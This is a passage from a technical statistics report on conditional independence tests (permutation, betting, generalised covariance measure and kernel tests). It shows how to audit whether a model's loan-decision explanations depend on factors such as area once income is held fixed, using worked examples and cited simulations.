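If a low-income applicant with q = 80% lives in A and a high-income applicant with q = 20% lives in B, that arrangement has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the swapped one has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A weighted shuffle therefore swaps them with probability 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 1/17. Two applicants with the same q are as likely to be swapped as not, just as in an ordinary shuffle within a band. For a full log, the computer makes a long series of random swaps, with the odds for each pair calculated this way.

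Keeping the real areas protects the conditional permutation test against one common mistake. Suppose the lender has opened branches in A since the archive was compiled, and the true odds that an applicant comes from A are now twice the estimate at every income. The conditional randomisation test would draw copies with too few people from A. In the conditional permutation test the error cancels, because every arrangement has the same number of people from A and the weights depend only on how the odds at one income compare with those at another. In the pair above, halving both odds leaves the real arrangement 16 times as likely as the swapped one. If the archive gives a wrong estimate of how the share from A changes with income, the error doesn't cancel and both tests can give wrong results.

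### Testing by betting

All these tests assume that the log is complete before analysis begins. An auditor of a live system will want to test as cases come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, this inflates the false alarm rate. Checking a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first rejection raises the rate to about 19%.

Testing by betting allows constant checking. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 in play money and bets against the null hypothesis on every new case. After case t, wealth becomes

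K(t) = K(t − 1) × (1 + v × κ).

Here v is the fraction of the wealth at stake, and κ, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. The auditor must choose the bet before seeing the case but may learn from earlier ones. The payoff must average zero if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1 divided by the significance level, which is 20 for a 5% test. In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts.

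The auditor can use the conditional randomisation test to build a fair bet. For each new applicant, they draw one synthetic area from q. To bet that explanations cite income more often in A than in B, they score an area 1 if it matches the explanation (A when income is cited, B when it isn't) and 0 otherwise. The payoff is the real area's score minus the synthetic area's score. If the explanation doesn't depend on area, the real and synthetic areas are interchangeable, so wins and losses are equally likely.

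In the dependent version, the auditor wins 20% of the bets on low-income applicants and loses 12%, and the rest leave the wealth unchanged. The best stake is a quarter of the wealth, so a win multiplies it by 1.25 and a loss by 0.75. At that rate, the wealth takes about 300 low-income applicants to reach 20, but the log has only 200. A bettor who knew the size of the gap could reach 20 with about 110 by adjusting the bet to each explanation. The shuffle easily found the dependence in the same log, so an auditor who already has all the data and needs only one verdict has little reason to bet.

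### Betting on concepts in image classifiers

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, used betting to test which concepts a classifier's predictions depend on. In this report's notation, they tested D, the model's score for a class such as "dog", rather than E, because the image classifiers they studied do not produce explanations. U was the amount of one concept in the image, such as "stick", and the conditioning set was the other concepts on a list, such as "tail" and "paws". In their main conditional test, they drew a synthetic value of the concept given all the others and bet that they could tell the real value from the synthetic one. The same procedure would work with a coded explanation in place of the score.

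They first checked the tests on generated images of coloured digits, where they knew the right answer. They trained a neural network to count the digits. The number of blue zeros affected the number of green fives, which affected the number of red threes, so blue zeros were related to red threes only through green fives. With the other digits held fixed, the test of whether the predicted number of red threes depended on blue zeros kept false alarms to the 5% level. The tests were less reliable at detecting real dependence. One version, which could detect only simple linear patterns, almost never found any. With only 100 images, another version ranked blue twos, which have no connection to red threes, above green fives.

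They then tested eight vision-language models, which link images to text, on photographs of animals. For each species they tested ten attributes it commonly has and ten it lacks, and expected the ten it has to rank highest. The average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.65 for the test with nothing held fixed, 0.57 for the conditional test, and 0.53 for an existing method that fits a simpler model to the concepts. These differences are small compared with the variation around each average, about 0.11 to 0.14. The expected ranking is also debatable, since a model might correctly use the absence of stripes to decide that an animal is not a zebra.

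For the animal photographs, the researchers used the models to measure how much of each concept an image contained, and had to estimate the distribution that produced the synthetic values. The guarantee on false alarms is exact only if that distribution is right. Teneggi and Sulam list the need for this distribution as a limitation, and add that the model may poorly represent a concept the user cares about.

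They also ranked concepts by how quickly the bettor's wealth reached the threshold, treating faster rejection as a sign of greater importance. This is reasonable for comparing concepts that vary equally freely. But if a concept can be predicted almost exactly from the others, its synthetic values will nearly match the real ones, and the wealth will grow slowly even if the model relies heavily on that concept.

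## Tests based on regression residuals

Shuffling and resampling compare the log with artificial copies of it, which a regression-based test doesn't need. The test predicts E and U from income, subtracts the predictions from the actual values, and checks whether the differences, called residuals, are correlated. If the explanations depend only on income, the residuals should be uncorrelated.

### Regression coefficients and partial correlation

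The most familiar version is a linear regression, which predicts E from a weighted sum of C and U. If the coefficient on U differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the researcher concludes that E depends on U. In the dependent version of the 400 applications, with income entered as a band, the coefficient on area is 0.125, the average of the 25-point gap among low-income applicants and the zero gap among high-income ones. The usual t-test gives p ≈ 0.005. Logistic regression, which is more common for a yes/no E, tests for the same dependence on the log-odds scale.

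The researcher can also compute the partial correlation by regressing E on C, regressing U on C, and correlating the two sets of residuals. Here the partial correlation is 0.14, and testing whether it is zero is equivalent to testing the coefficient. Shah and Peters note that if all three variables are jointly normal and the regressions are linear, the partial correlation is zero exactly when E ⟂ U | C holds.

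When a regression uses exact incomes instead of two income bands, it can assume the wrong relationship between income and E. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and area A has a lot of housing reserved for people earning under $30,000, so 80% of applicants below that figure come from A, compared with 20% of those above it. The model's explanations cite income for 90% of applicants below $30,000 and 10% of those above, regardless of area, so they are perfectly selective. But a linear regression of E on exact income and area gives area a coefficient of about 0.20, and with 400 applicants the test rejects the hypothesis that this coefficient is zero in more than 99% of samples.

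The test rejects because a straight line can't fit the sharp drop at the cutoff. Fitted to income alone, the line predicts a rate of 54% at $30,000, where the true rate falls from 90% to 10%. Area helps predict which side of the cutoff an applicant is on, so its coefficient absorbs the part of income's effect that the line misses. A logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve instead, but that curve can't drop so sharply and stay flat on both sides either, so the test still rejects in most samples.

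In *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) suspect that such misfits are the norm. They point out that flexible machine-learning methods usually beat simple parametric models in prediction competitions, which would be odd if the simple models were close to the truth. They say a poor model can also make an important variable look unimportant.

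### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters' test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), keeps the idea of partial correlation but lets the researcher use any regression method:

1. Predict E from C, and call the prediction ê.
2. Predict U from C, and call the prediction û.
3. For each applicant, multiply the two residuals: R = (E − ê) × (U − û).
4. Divide the mean of R by its standard error, which gives T = √n × mean(R) ÷ sd(R).
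5. Compare T with a standard normal distribution. A 5% test rejects if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If applicants with a higher U than expected also tend to have a higher E than expected, the products are mostly positive. If E and U are independent given income, positive and negative products cancel on average.

For the dependent version of the 400 applications, the predictions are the band means, which are 0.8 and 0.1 for E, and 0.8 and 0.2 for U, where U is 1 for applicants from A.

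| Income | Area | Blames income | Applications | E − ê | U − û | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | Yes | 136 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Low | A | No | 24 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| Low | B | Yes | 24 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |
| Low | B | No | 16 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| High | A | Yes | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| High | A | No | 36 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| High | B | Yes | 16 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.18 |
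| High | B | No | 144 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 8 in the low band and 0 in the high band, so their mean is 8/400 = 0.02. Their standard deviation is about 0.164, which makes T = 20 × 0.02 ÷ 0.164 ≈ 2.44 and p ≈ 0.015.

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test used the same total of 8 but gave p ≈ 0.005. It calculates how much the total would vary if area made no difference, whereas the GCM uses the spread of the observed products. The 16 low-income applicants from B whose explanations don't cite income have by far the largest products in that band, and there would be only eight of them under independence. The dependence therefore inflates the GCM's standard error as well as the mean. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is the better choice when C has only two values. The GCM is useful when C is an exact income or a list of several properties.

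The size of the mean product is hard to interpret. Dividing it by the mean squared residual of U, here 0.16, recovers the regression coefficient of 0.125, which is easier to report.

### Why the errors multiply

The GCM is reliable only if its two predictions are accurate. In the housing example, predicting with straight lines gives a T of about 4.6 and the same false finding as the linear regression. Predicting with a method that can find the cutoff at $30,000, such as a decision tree, removes the problem.

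The predictions needn't be perfect, however. Each residual is true noise plus the error of the prediction, so the product of two residuals has four parts:

- noise in E × noise in U,
- noise in E × error in û,
- error in ê × noise in U,
- error in ê × error in û.

When E ⟂ U | C holds, the first part averages to zero. The second and third also average to roughly zero, because at any given income the noise is as likely to push the product up as down. Only the fourth part can create a lasting bias, and it is small if either error is small. This is why the accuracy condition given earlier requires the product of the two mean squared errors, rather than each one separately, to shrink faster than 1/n.

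In the earlier example with 40,000 applicants, errors of five points in both predictions produced false alarms 88% of the time. If the researcher cuts the error in û to one point and leaves the error in ê at five, the rate falls to about 10%. The bias in the housing example also required two mistakes. If the share from A had fallen in a straight line as income rose, the linear regression's area coefficient would have been unbiased, even with the wrong curve for E. An archive of old applications is therefore valuable, since it improves û.

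The condition gets harder to meet as the conditioning set grows. With d variables held fixed, at least one of the two regression functions needs roughly d/2 derivatives, which is a strong assumption when d is ten. Simpler structure can replace smoothness, for instance if only a few of the ten variables matter and their effects are linear.

### Testing the residuals for too much

The GCM checks only whether the residuals are correlated. Some researchers have proposed testing whether they are fully independent, but E ⟂ U | C does not imply that the residuals are independent.

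Shah and Peters give an example with three independent standard normal variables, C, N₁ and N₂. They set E = C × N₁ and U = C × N₂. E and U are independent given C, so the null hypothesis is true. Both have mean zero at every value of C, so even perfect regressions on C leave E and U unchanged as residuals. When C is far from zero, both residuals tend to be large in magnitude. Their squares therefore have a correlation of 0.25, and an independence test that can detect this will wrongly reject the null hypothesis.

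The same happens with loans. In the version of the 400 applications where the explanations depend on income alone, the residual of E is 0.2 or −0.8 for low incomes and 0.9 or −0.1 for high ones. Its value therefore identifies the income band, which determines the values the residual of U can take. The residuals are strongly dependent, although the explanations are selective.

Ordinary partial correlation also fails in Shah and Peters' example, for a different reason. Its standard error is correct only if the variance of the product of the residuals equals the product of their variances. In this example the variance of the product is three times as large, so in large samples a 5% test rejects about 26% of the time. The GCM avoids this problem by estimating the variance of the products directly.

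Shah and Peters also ran simulations, using boosted regression trees (a method that adds up many small decision trees) for the GCM's predictions. They tested five cases where conditional independence held, with sample sizes from 50 to 400 and 100 data sets for each. With so few data sets, they treated any rejection rate below 11% as compatible with a true rate of 5%. The GCM could keep its false rejection rate to about 5% once the sample was large enough to estimate the averages well, but the test of full independence between the residuals could not. They then added 0.2 × U to E to break the conditional independence. The GCM, the residual-independence test and a kernel test all detected this, especially in larger samples, but the residual prediction test did not.

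A separate simulation showed the limits of the GCM. E and U both followed the same wavy curve in C, with independent noise. At each sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000), Shah and Peters found a curve with enough waves to push the false alarm rate above 5%. The trees could not fit the waves, so the predictions of E and U were wrong at the same values of C.

### Gaps that cancel

Like the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, the GCM can miss a dependence that changes sign, because it averages over all incomes. In the low band of the running example, the rate is 25 points higher in A. If the explanations in the high band instead cited income for none of the 40 applicants from A and 40 of the 160 from B (0% against 25%), the products would add up to 8 in the low band and −8 in the high band. T would then be exactly zero, even though area makes a difference of 25 points in both bands.

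More data does not help when the gaps also cancel in the population. He and colleagues construct a case in which the correlation between the residuals rises and falls like a sine wave as C changes. The correlation averages zero, so the GCM can't detect the dependence.

One remedy is to multiply each product by a weight that depends on income. *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021) proposes two ways to choose the weight. In the example, a weight of +1 for low incomes and −1 for high ones changes the total from 0 to 16, and T becomes 5.2. If conditional independence holds, the products average zero at every income, so the expected total stays at zero for any weights chosen in advance.

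Their first method estimates the weight. The researcher sets aside part of the log, computes residual products there, predicts their sign from income, and uses the predicted sign as the weight in the rest of the log. The two parts must be separate because otherwise each applicant's weight could be the sign of their own product, which would make every weighted product positive. On the 400 applications with perfectly selective explanations, that would produce a T of 13.7.

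Setting data aside reduces power when the plain GCM would have worked. In the running example, the expected T is 2.44, which gives the plain test about 68% power. If 30% of the log is used to choose the weight, the expected T falls to about 2.04 and the power to 53% at the same cutoff, even if the chosen weight is ideal. He and colleagues raise the more serious concern that, if the regressions are poor, the estimated weight may pick out the incomes where the regressions' errors line up, which increases the false alarm rate.

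The other method fixes several weights in advance and uses the largest T in absolute value. Scheidegger and colleagues suggest eight weights, one constant and the others switching from −1 to +1 at various incomes. This doesn't require splitting the data, but the cutoff has to rise because the researcher has eight chances to reject. The simplest correction divides the 5% by eight, which gives a cutoff of 2.73. Their cutoff is lower because it accounts for the correlation between the eight statistics, but a T of 2.44 might still be below it.

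When E and U are both yes/no variables, an estimated weight can in principle reveal any dependence, provided the sample is large and the researcher can estimate the sign well. This is because two yes/no variables are independent at a given income exactly when the product of their residuals averages zero there. With other kinds of variables, some dependence can go undetected.

### When the weight does not help

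Suppose U is the applicant's age, and the explanations cite income more often for young and old applicants than for those in between. If ages are distributed symmetrically around their average at every income, the products of the residuals for younger and older applicants cancel. The products then average zero at each income, so weighting them by any function of income alone still gives an average of zero. Lundborg and colleagues give a simpler example, in which E is the square of U plus noise and C has no effect.

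A researcher who suspects this pattern can replace age with its distance from the average. The projected covariance measure, which Lundborg and colleagues propose, learns the right transformation from the data:

1. Split the log into two halves.
2. In the first half, predict E from C and U together, then subtract the part of this prediction that C alone can predict. What remains is a function f that describes what U seems to add.
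3. Give f less weight where E is noisier. This step can improve power but isn't essential.
4. In the second half, compute f for every applicant and run the GCM with f in place of U.
5. Reject only if T is large and positive, above 1.645 for a 5% test, since f was built to go up when E does.

In the age example, f would be high for the young and the old, and the residuals of E would correlate with it.

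The test is harder to justify when U adds nothing. The true f is then zero and its estimate is only noise, so the numerator and denominator of T both approach zero. This does no harm in a linear model, where the estimated f is U times a small slope that appears in both and cancels except for its sign. With flexible methods the cancellation is less exact, and the proofs need further conditions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, consider these conditions strong and list the test among those without a general guarantee on false alarms. They are promoting a rival test, but their objection is fair as a point about the theory. In simulations by Lundborg and colleagues, however, the normal approximation also held up with random forests.

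The test uses half the log to learn f, and its result may change with a different random split. Lundborg and colleagues therefore recommend averaging T over many splits. Comparing the average with 1.645 is usually conservative, because averages vary less than single values, but a guarantee that covers every case requires a cutoff of about 2.06.

The projected measure also tests a slightly narrower hypothesis, that the average of E does not depend on U once C is fixed. If E is yes/no, the average determines the whole distribution, so testing the average is enough. But area could make a score more variable without changing its average, and this test would not detect that.

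### Choosing the regressions and splitting the data

If income is recorded in a few bands, the natural prediction is the mean within each band. If income is recorded exactly, a researcher can try smooth curves and boosted trees and keep whichever predicts best on data it was not fitted to. The two regressions can use different methods, since E may drop suddenly at an income cutoff while the share from A changes gradually. Shah and Peters chose the depth of their trees by ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the model on nine tenths of the data, checks it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until each tenth has been used for checking.

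Rerunning the test with a second regression method that predicts about equally well is a useful check. If T moves from 3 to 1, the first result may have come from errors in the regressions. If T stays near 3, the first result is somewhat more credible, although both methods could miss the same feature of the data.

Whether to split the log depends on the test. For the plain GCM, Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting the regressions on the same cases that the test uses, because predictions for unseen applicants tend to have larger errors. Lundborg et al. found in one simulation that these errors were sometimes much larger. The advice assumes a regression method that doesn't memorise the data, since a tree with a separate leaf for every applicant would leave no residuals to test. An estimated weight or f, by contrast, must come from separate cases. He et al. warn that splitting alone doesn't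 eliminate false alarms, because predictions that are wrong in the same places for both variables remain wrong on new data.

For a yes/no E and U, a sensible default is the plain GCM plus one or two weights fixed before looking at the explanations, such as one that switches sign at the median income. The added weights guard against the simplest cancellations and have little downside. The projected measure makes more sense for long logs and for factors such as age, where the researcher can't predict the shape of the effect.

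### Several uncited factors at once

An auditor will usually suspect more than one uncited factor. With ten factors, testing each at 5% would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of logs if the tests were independent. Shah and Peters compute a T for each factor and use the largest in absolute value. To find the cutoff, they simulate sets of normal variables with the same correlations as the residual products and record the largest absolute value in each set. The cutoff is about 2.8 for ten unrelated factors and stays close to 1.96 for ten near-copies of one factor. The T of 2.44 for area would therefore be significant if the ten factors were near-copies, but not if they were unrelated.

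They prefer the largest T to a sum of squares because regression errors add up in a sum. The largest T also works well if only one or two factors matter, but less well if many factors each have a small effect, as with the words that make a letter sound educated.

For that case, Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, test a whole group together. Applied to explanations, the method trains one model to predict E from everything and another with the suspect group blanked out, then compares the two models' errors on cases neither has seen. If the first model predicts reliably better, the group matters. When the error measure is cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities, the null hypothesis is exactly that E is independent of the whole group given the rest. The researcher can repeat the test on different splits of the data into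 training and test sets, usually three to ten times, and combine the p-values. With five splits, one option is to multiply the third smallest p-value by 5/3.

If the group adds nothing, the two models have almost the same errors and the comparison becomes unstable, so Dai and colleagues add artificial noise to it. Lundborg and colleagues show that the method's generality comes with lower power. If all the effects in a group are half as large, a good residual-based test needs about four times as many cases to find them, but a comparison of prediction errors can need sixteen times as many. The projected measure can also take a whole group as U, so it is usually the better choice when the log is short. Either test would show only that something in the group matters, not which factor it was.

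## Kernel tests for explanations that are texts or vectors

Coding an explanation as yes or no can hide important differences, such as the two opposite framings of the debt ratio in the religion example. An embedding of the full text keeps more detail, but it has hundreds of coordinates, and a researcher can't know in advance which might vary with U. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) could test every coordinate, but only for differences in the average. Kernel tests compare whole explanations with each other, and with a suitable kernel and enough data they can detect any form of dependence.

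### From similarities to average features

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two objects are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²).

Two identical objects have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between objects grows. It falls more slowly when the width σ is larger. Suppose E is a rating, from 0 to 10, of how heavily an explanation relies on income, and σ is 2. Ratings of 5 and 6 then have a similarity of 0.88, and ratings of 5 and 9 have a similarity of 0.14. The distance between two texts is the distance between their embeddings.

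A kernel also corresponds to a list of features. The similarity of two objects is their feature lists multiplied entry by entry and summed. If the features of a rating x are x and x², for example, the similarity of two ratings is x·x′ + x²·x′². Averaging the features over a group gives the mean of x and the mean of x², so two groups with the same mean but different spreads have different average features. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list, and the averages of its features determine the whole distribution. The test uses only similarities, so it doesn't require writing out the list.

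The conditional mean embedding of E is the average feature list of the explanations at a given income. ("Embedding" here refers to the feature list, not to the embedding of a text.) If E is yes/no and its only feature is E itself, this is simply the rate at which explanations cite income at that income level. Kernel ridge regression estimates the average from m training cases. Its prediction for income c is a weighted sum of the features φ of the training explanations:

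μ̂(c) = w₁φ(e₁) + … + wₘφ(eₘ), with weights w = (K + λmI)⁻¹k(c).

K is the table of similarities between the training incomes, k(c) lists their similarities to c, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty λ makes the predictions smoother. Roughly, applicants with incomes close to c get the most weight.

This method still assumes that explanations change gradually with income, but the assumption is weaker than in some tests that shuffle within bins. Suppose every explanation quotes the applicant's exact income. No explanation written for someone earning $31,400 could then occur for someone earning $31,500, so the two distributions don't overlap. But the texts are nearly identical, so their average features are close. More generally, as He and colleagues point out, average features can change slowly even where the distributions change abruptly.

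### The test step by step

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, introduced the kernel conditional independence (KCI) test. The version that He and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Divide the log into a training part and a test part.
2. In the training part, learn to predict the features of E from C, and the features of U from C.
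3. In the test part, subtract the predictions from the actual features. Each applicant now has a list of residual features for E and another for U.
4. For every pair of applicants, compute three similarities: between their E residuals, between their U residuals, and between their values of C.
5. Multiply the three similarities and average the result over all pairs.
6. Reject conditional independence if the average is above a threshold.

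Suppose that, among low-income applicants, explanations tend to be harsher for those from A than for those from B. Two applicants from A usually have similar residuals for both E and U, so the product of the two similarities is positive. An applicant from A and one from B have opposite residuals for both, so both similarities are negative and their product is again positive. If area makes no difference, positive and negative products cancel on average. Weighting the products by the similarity of incomes makes pairs with similar incomes count most.

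The dependent version of the 400 applications gives a simple example. We use the yes/no values of E and U as their features and the band averages as predictions, and we set the similarity of two incomes to 1 if they are in the same band and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, we also include each applicant's pair with themselves and skip the final division. Each band then contributes the square of the sum of its residual products. These sums were 8 for low incomes and 0 for high incomes, so the statistic is 8² + 0² = 64.

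### Setting the threshold

If E ⟂ U | C holds and the predictions are exact, then in large samples the suitably scaled statistic follows a chi-squared mixture, a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. In the example the mixture is 8.0 × Z₁² + 2.9 × Z₂², where each weight is the sum of the squared residual products in one band. The p-value is the probability that this mixture exceeds 64, which is about 0.006.

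With text, the mixture can have hundreds of terms. Zhang and colleagues either simulate it or approximate it by a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. In their simulations, the approximation rejected true null hypotheses slightly too often, but He and colleagues describe it as conservative, so the direction of its error on a new log is hard to predict.

Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, use a wild bootstrap instead. They flip the sign of each applicant's E residuals at random, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of recomputed statistics that exceed the original. Flipping the signs breaks any systematic link between the residuals of E and U but leaves their sizes unchanged.

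Unlike a shuffle within income bands, the wild bootstrap has no exact guarantee. Pogodin and colleagues prove that its false alarm rate is right in large samples if the training set grows fast enough relative to the test set. In the most favourable case their proof covers, the training set has to grow faster than the square of the test set's size. A larger test set therefore needs much better predictions, though 200 test cases don't necessarily require 40,000 training cases.

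### The GCM as a near-special case

The GCM checks whether the average product of the residuals is zero. KCI gives almost the same test if the features of E and U are the numbers themselves and every pair of incomes has a similarity of 1. KCI squares the average and therefore loses its sign. The two kernels on income give these statistics for the 400 applications:

| Similarity of incomes | Area gap of 25 points in low band only | Gaps of +25 and −25 points |
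|---|---|---|
| 1 for every pair | (8 + 0)² = 64 | (8 − 8)² = 0 |
| 1 within a band, 0 across bands | 8² + 0² = 64 | 8² + (−8)² = 128 |

With a similarity of 1 for every pair, the p-value for the low-band gap is about 0.015, the same as for the GCM. Comparing only within bands lowers it to 0.006. This comparison also detects the opposite gaps, with a p-value well below 0.001, while the GCM misses them completely. The weighted GCM corresponds to a kernel that multiplies the weights of the two incomes.

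For embeddings, the two tests also combine coordinates differently. The GCM uses the largest standardised covariance between any coordinate of E and any coordinate of U, while KCI with plain numbers as features sums the squares of all the covariances. As with several uncited factors, the sum is better at detecting many small effects, which a change in tone might produce, but it also adds up the regression errors.

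Gaussian kernels on E and U also detect dependence that does not appear as a correlation. Pogodin and colleagues simulated vectors in which part of the noise in E was the square of part of the noise in U. The GCM almost never rejected conditional independence, while KCI nearly always did. Some of KCI's apparent power came from regression errors, which also made it reject too often when E and U were conditionally independent.

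### What counts as a similar income

The kernel on C determines which applicants the test compares. If its width is $50,000, gaps at low and high incomes can cancel. If it is $50, hardly any two applicants count as having similar incomes, so the test has little to average. Earlier work usually reused the kernel that best predicted E or U from C. He et al. show that this can be a poor choice, because E may follow a broad trend in income while its dependence on area changes over a much shorter range of incomes.

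Their main simulation is the earlier example in which the correlation between the residuals follows a sine wave. C is a single normally distributed variable, E is cos(C) plus noise, U is exp(C) plus noise, and the correlation between the two noise terms is sin(βC). If the noise has a variance of 1 and β is 2, their formula gives a true KCI of about 0.003 for a kernel width of 0.01, 0.10 for 0.5, and 0.0007 for 10. The GCM corresponds to an infinite width, where the value is exactly zero.

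To choose the width, He and colleagues maximize the ratio of the estimated KCI to its estimated standard deviation on the training data. They then run the test on separate data. With β = 3 and 200 test cases, the tuned test found most of the real dependence, while the untuned KCI test usually missed it.

But tuning can also make the test detect dependence that isn't there. With 200 training cases, some widths produced many false rejections, and those widths tended to have the highest ratios because the errors of the two regressions resembled dependence. With 1,000 training cases, the false rejection rate stayed near 5% at every width. In an ordinary independence test, tuning on separate data doesn't raise the false rejection rate, because a permutation sets the right threshold for any kernel, but the KCI threshold depends on the regressions being accurate.

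### How prediction errors become false rejections

Let Δ_E(c) and Δ_U(c) be the errors in the predicted features at income c. If conditional independence holds, and the features are plain numbers, the statistic doesn't average zero but

average of k(C, C′) × Δ_E(C)Δ_E(C′) × Δ_U(C)Δ_U(C′),

where C and C′ are the incomes of two applicants. Errors usually change gradually with income, so if the prediction for E is too low at $30,000, it is probably too low at $31,000 as well. The same goes for U. For applicants with similar incomes, both products of errors therefore tend to be positive, and so does the whole average. A larger test set doesn't reduce this bias, but it lowers the threshold roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the predictions don't improve, the test will eventually reject almost every time.

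He and colleagues studied this using a C with three coordinates. E, U and the correlation between their noise terms all depended on the same coordinate in one version, and each on a different coordinate in the other. They used 200 training cases, 200 test cases and a tuned kernel, and ran each version 100 times at a nominal level of 5%.

| What E, U and their dependence follow | False rejections | Missed dependence |
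|---|---|---|
| The same coordinate of C | 21% | 0% |
| Different coordinates of C | 10% | 8% |

The regressions for E and U tend to be wrong at the same values of C when they share a coordinate, and these errors can combine into a false signal. This happens less often with separate coordinates because the errors are less closely related. With only 100 runs, the rates are uncertain by several percentage points. The 0% rate for missed dependence overstates how well the test works, since the errors that cause false rejections also help it reject when the dependence is real.

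The shared version is closer to the loan example, where income is worth holding fixed because it both affects the explanations and differs between the areas. Both regressions therefore have to depend on the same variable.

In these simulations, tuning slightly reduced false rejections when there was a shared coordinate, probably because the tuned kernel ignored the two irrelevant coordinates. Tuning could increase false rejections when the coordinates were separate and the regressions were poorly trained.

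In an experiment on real photographs, a less accurate regression made the evidence of dependence look stronger. Zhang, Huang and colleagues had tested whether a region of a face helps predict a person's age when the rest of the photograph is known. Using a neural network pretrained on a large image collection, they obtained p-values above 5%, which suggested that the regions they masked were not critical. When He and colleagues repeated the test on the same photographs with the same network trained from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region. Nobody knows whether the regions really matter, so this doesn't prove that the lower p-values were misleading.

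KCI's false rejection rates stayed close to the nominal 1% and 5% in simulations that Zhang and colleagues ran with one to five conditioning variables and 200 or 400 cases. The simulated relationships were smooth, and the researchers tuned the regressions carefully. The test seems to work well when the regressions are easy, but a researcher with a real log can't assume they are.

### Why splitting the log is not enough

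Fitting the regressions on separate cases keeps them from overfitting to the noise in the test cases, but it doesn't remove errors that depend on income.

Suppose again that explanations cite income for 90% of applicants earning under $30,000 and 10% of those earning more, and that the share of applicants from A also drops sharply at $30,000. A researcher could train the two regressions on completely different applicants and test them on a third group. If both regressions use a Gaussian kernel with a width of $5,000, both will still smooth out the drop. Both predictions will be too low just below $30,000 and too high just above it, so the products of their errors will be positive on both sides.

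More training data helps if it lets the regressions follow the drop more closely. For a log of fixed length, this means using most of the cases for training. With 1,200 explanations, training on 1,000 and testing on 200 is probably safer than using 600 for each, but a test on 200 has less power and can detect only fairly large differences.

### CIRCE and SplitKCI

An archive of old applications without explanations can improve the prediction of U from C but not the prediction of E. CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance) is useful here because it needs only the prediction of U. It multiplies the residual features of U by the original features of E. If the prediction of U is exact, the true value of the statistic is still zero if and only if E ⟂ U | C.

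However, leaving E unadjusted means that it still contains everything income explains, so errors in predicting U are more likely to correlate with it. In one of Pogodin and colleagues' simulations, C was a random point on a circle, and E and U were each equal to C plus a little noise. CIRCE reached the nominal 5% false-positive rate only when it had 1,000 cases for predicting U. As that number grew, CIRCE also missed real dependence about 90% of the time, while KCI nearly always found it.

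SplitKCI, which Pogodin and colleagues propose, keeps both predictions but trains the one for E twice, on separate halves of the training data. When it compares two applicants, it subtracts the first version's prediction from one applicant's features and the second version's from the other's. Chance errors in the two versions are unrelated, so they no longer multiply into a bias. With m training examples, the error of such regressions shrinks at best in proportion to m^(−1/4). At that rate, training each version on half the data raises its error by only about 19%, and halving the error would take 16 times as much data.

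SplitKCI doesn't remove the errors that come from smoothing, because they are the same in both halves. In the example with the drop at $30,000, both versions would still be too low on one side of the drop and too high on the other. SplitKCI also still needs a good prediction of U.

The simulations reflect these limits. On the circle, SplitKCI approached the nominal level faster than KCI or CIRCE. In a harder case with abrupt changes in C, it reached the nominal level with 100 cases for predicting E and extra cases for predicting U, but only after the researchers let it select from several types of kernel. With 40 conditioning variables, none of the kernel tests reached the nominal level, though they did much better than the GCM. He et al., four of whom developed SplitKCI, write that the method is "far from solving the issue".

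Pogodin and colleagues also applied the tests to car insurance prices from four US states, asking whether prices depend on whether a neighbourhood has a large minority population once the driver's risk is fixed. To measure the false alarm rate on such data, they shuffled prices among drivers with similar risk. KCI and SplitKCI then rejected about 5% of the time, the intended rate. On the real prices, both rejected in all four states. This problem closely resembles the loan example, except that the outcome is a number rather than a text.

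*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a sequential version of KCI that lets an auditor test cases as they arrive. Betting doesn't avoid the problem either, because when the conditional mean embeddings are estimated rather than exact, the bets are only approximately centred at zero under the null hypothesis.

### Choices for a log of texts

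None of these experiments used embeddings of explanations, so their results are only a rough guide for text.

An embedding also picks up facts restated from the application, so it is better to embed only the passage that gives the reason and to remove place names. To hold the decision fixed, the researcher can set the similarity of C to zero for any two applicants with different decisions and include the decision in both regressions. If each application has several explanations, the researcher can average the features over the runs so that each application counts once.

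**Kernel widths.** Default widths designed for data with few variables can fail badly on embeddings. Zhang and colleagues scale every variable to a variance of 1 and use a width of 0.8 for samples of up to 200. With 768 independent coordinates, two typical texts would be about 39 units apart and their similarity would be e^(−1200), or practically zero, so every explanation would count as unlike every other. A common alternative sets the width to the median distance between pairs, which gives a typical pair a similarity of 0.61. A linear kernel, which takes the dot product of the embeddings, is another sensible starting point. It can detect only shifts in the average embedding, but we would expect such a shift if explanations for one area were consistently harsher.

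If area is a yes/no variable, a linear kernel on U loses no information. For income, the kernel width should reflect the range over which a gap might plausibly change. The researcher should fix the width before looking at the explanations, unless there are enough training cases to tune it safely.

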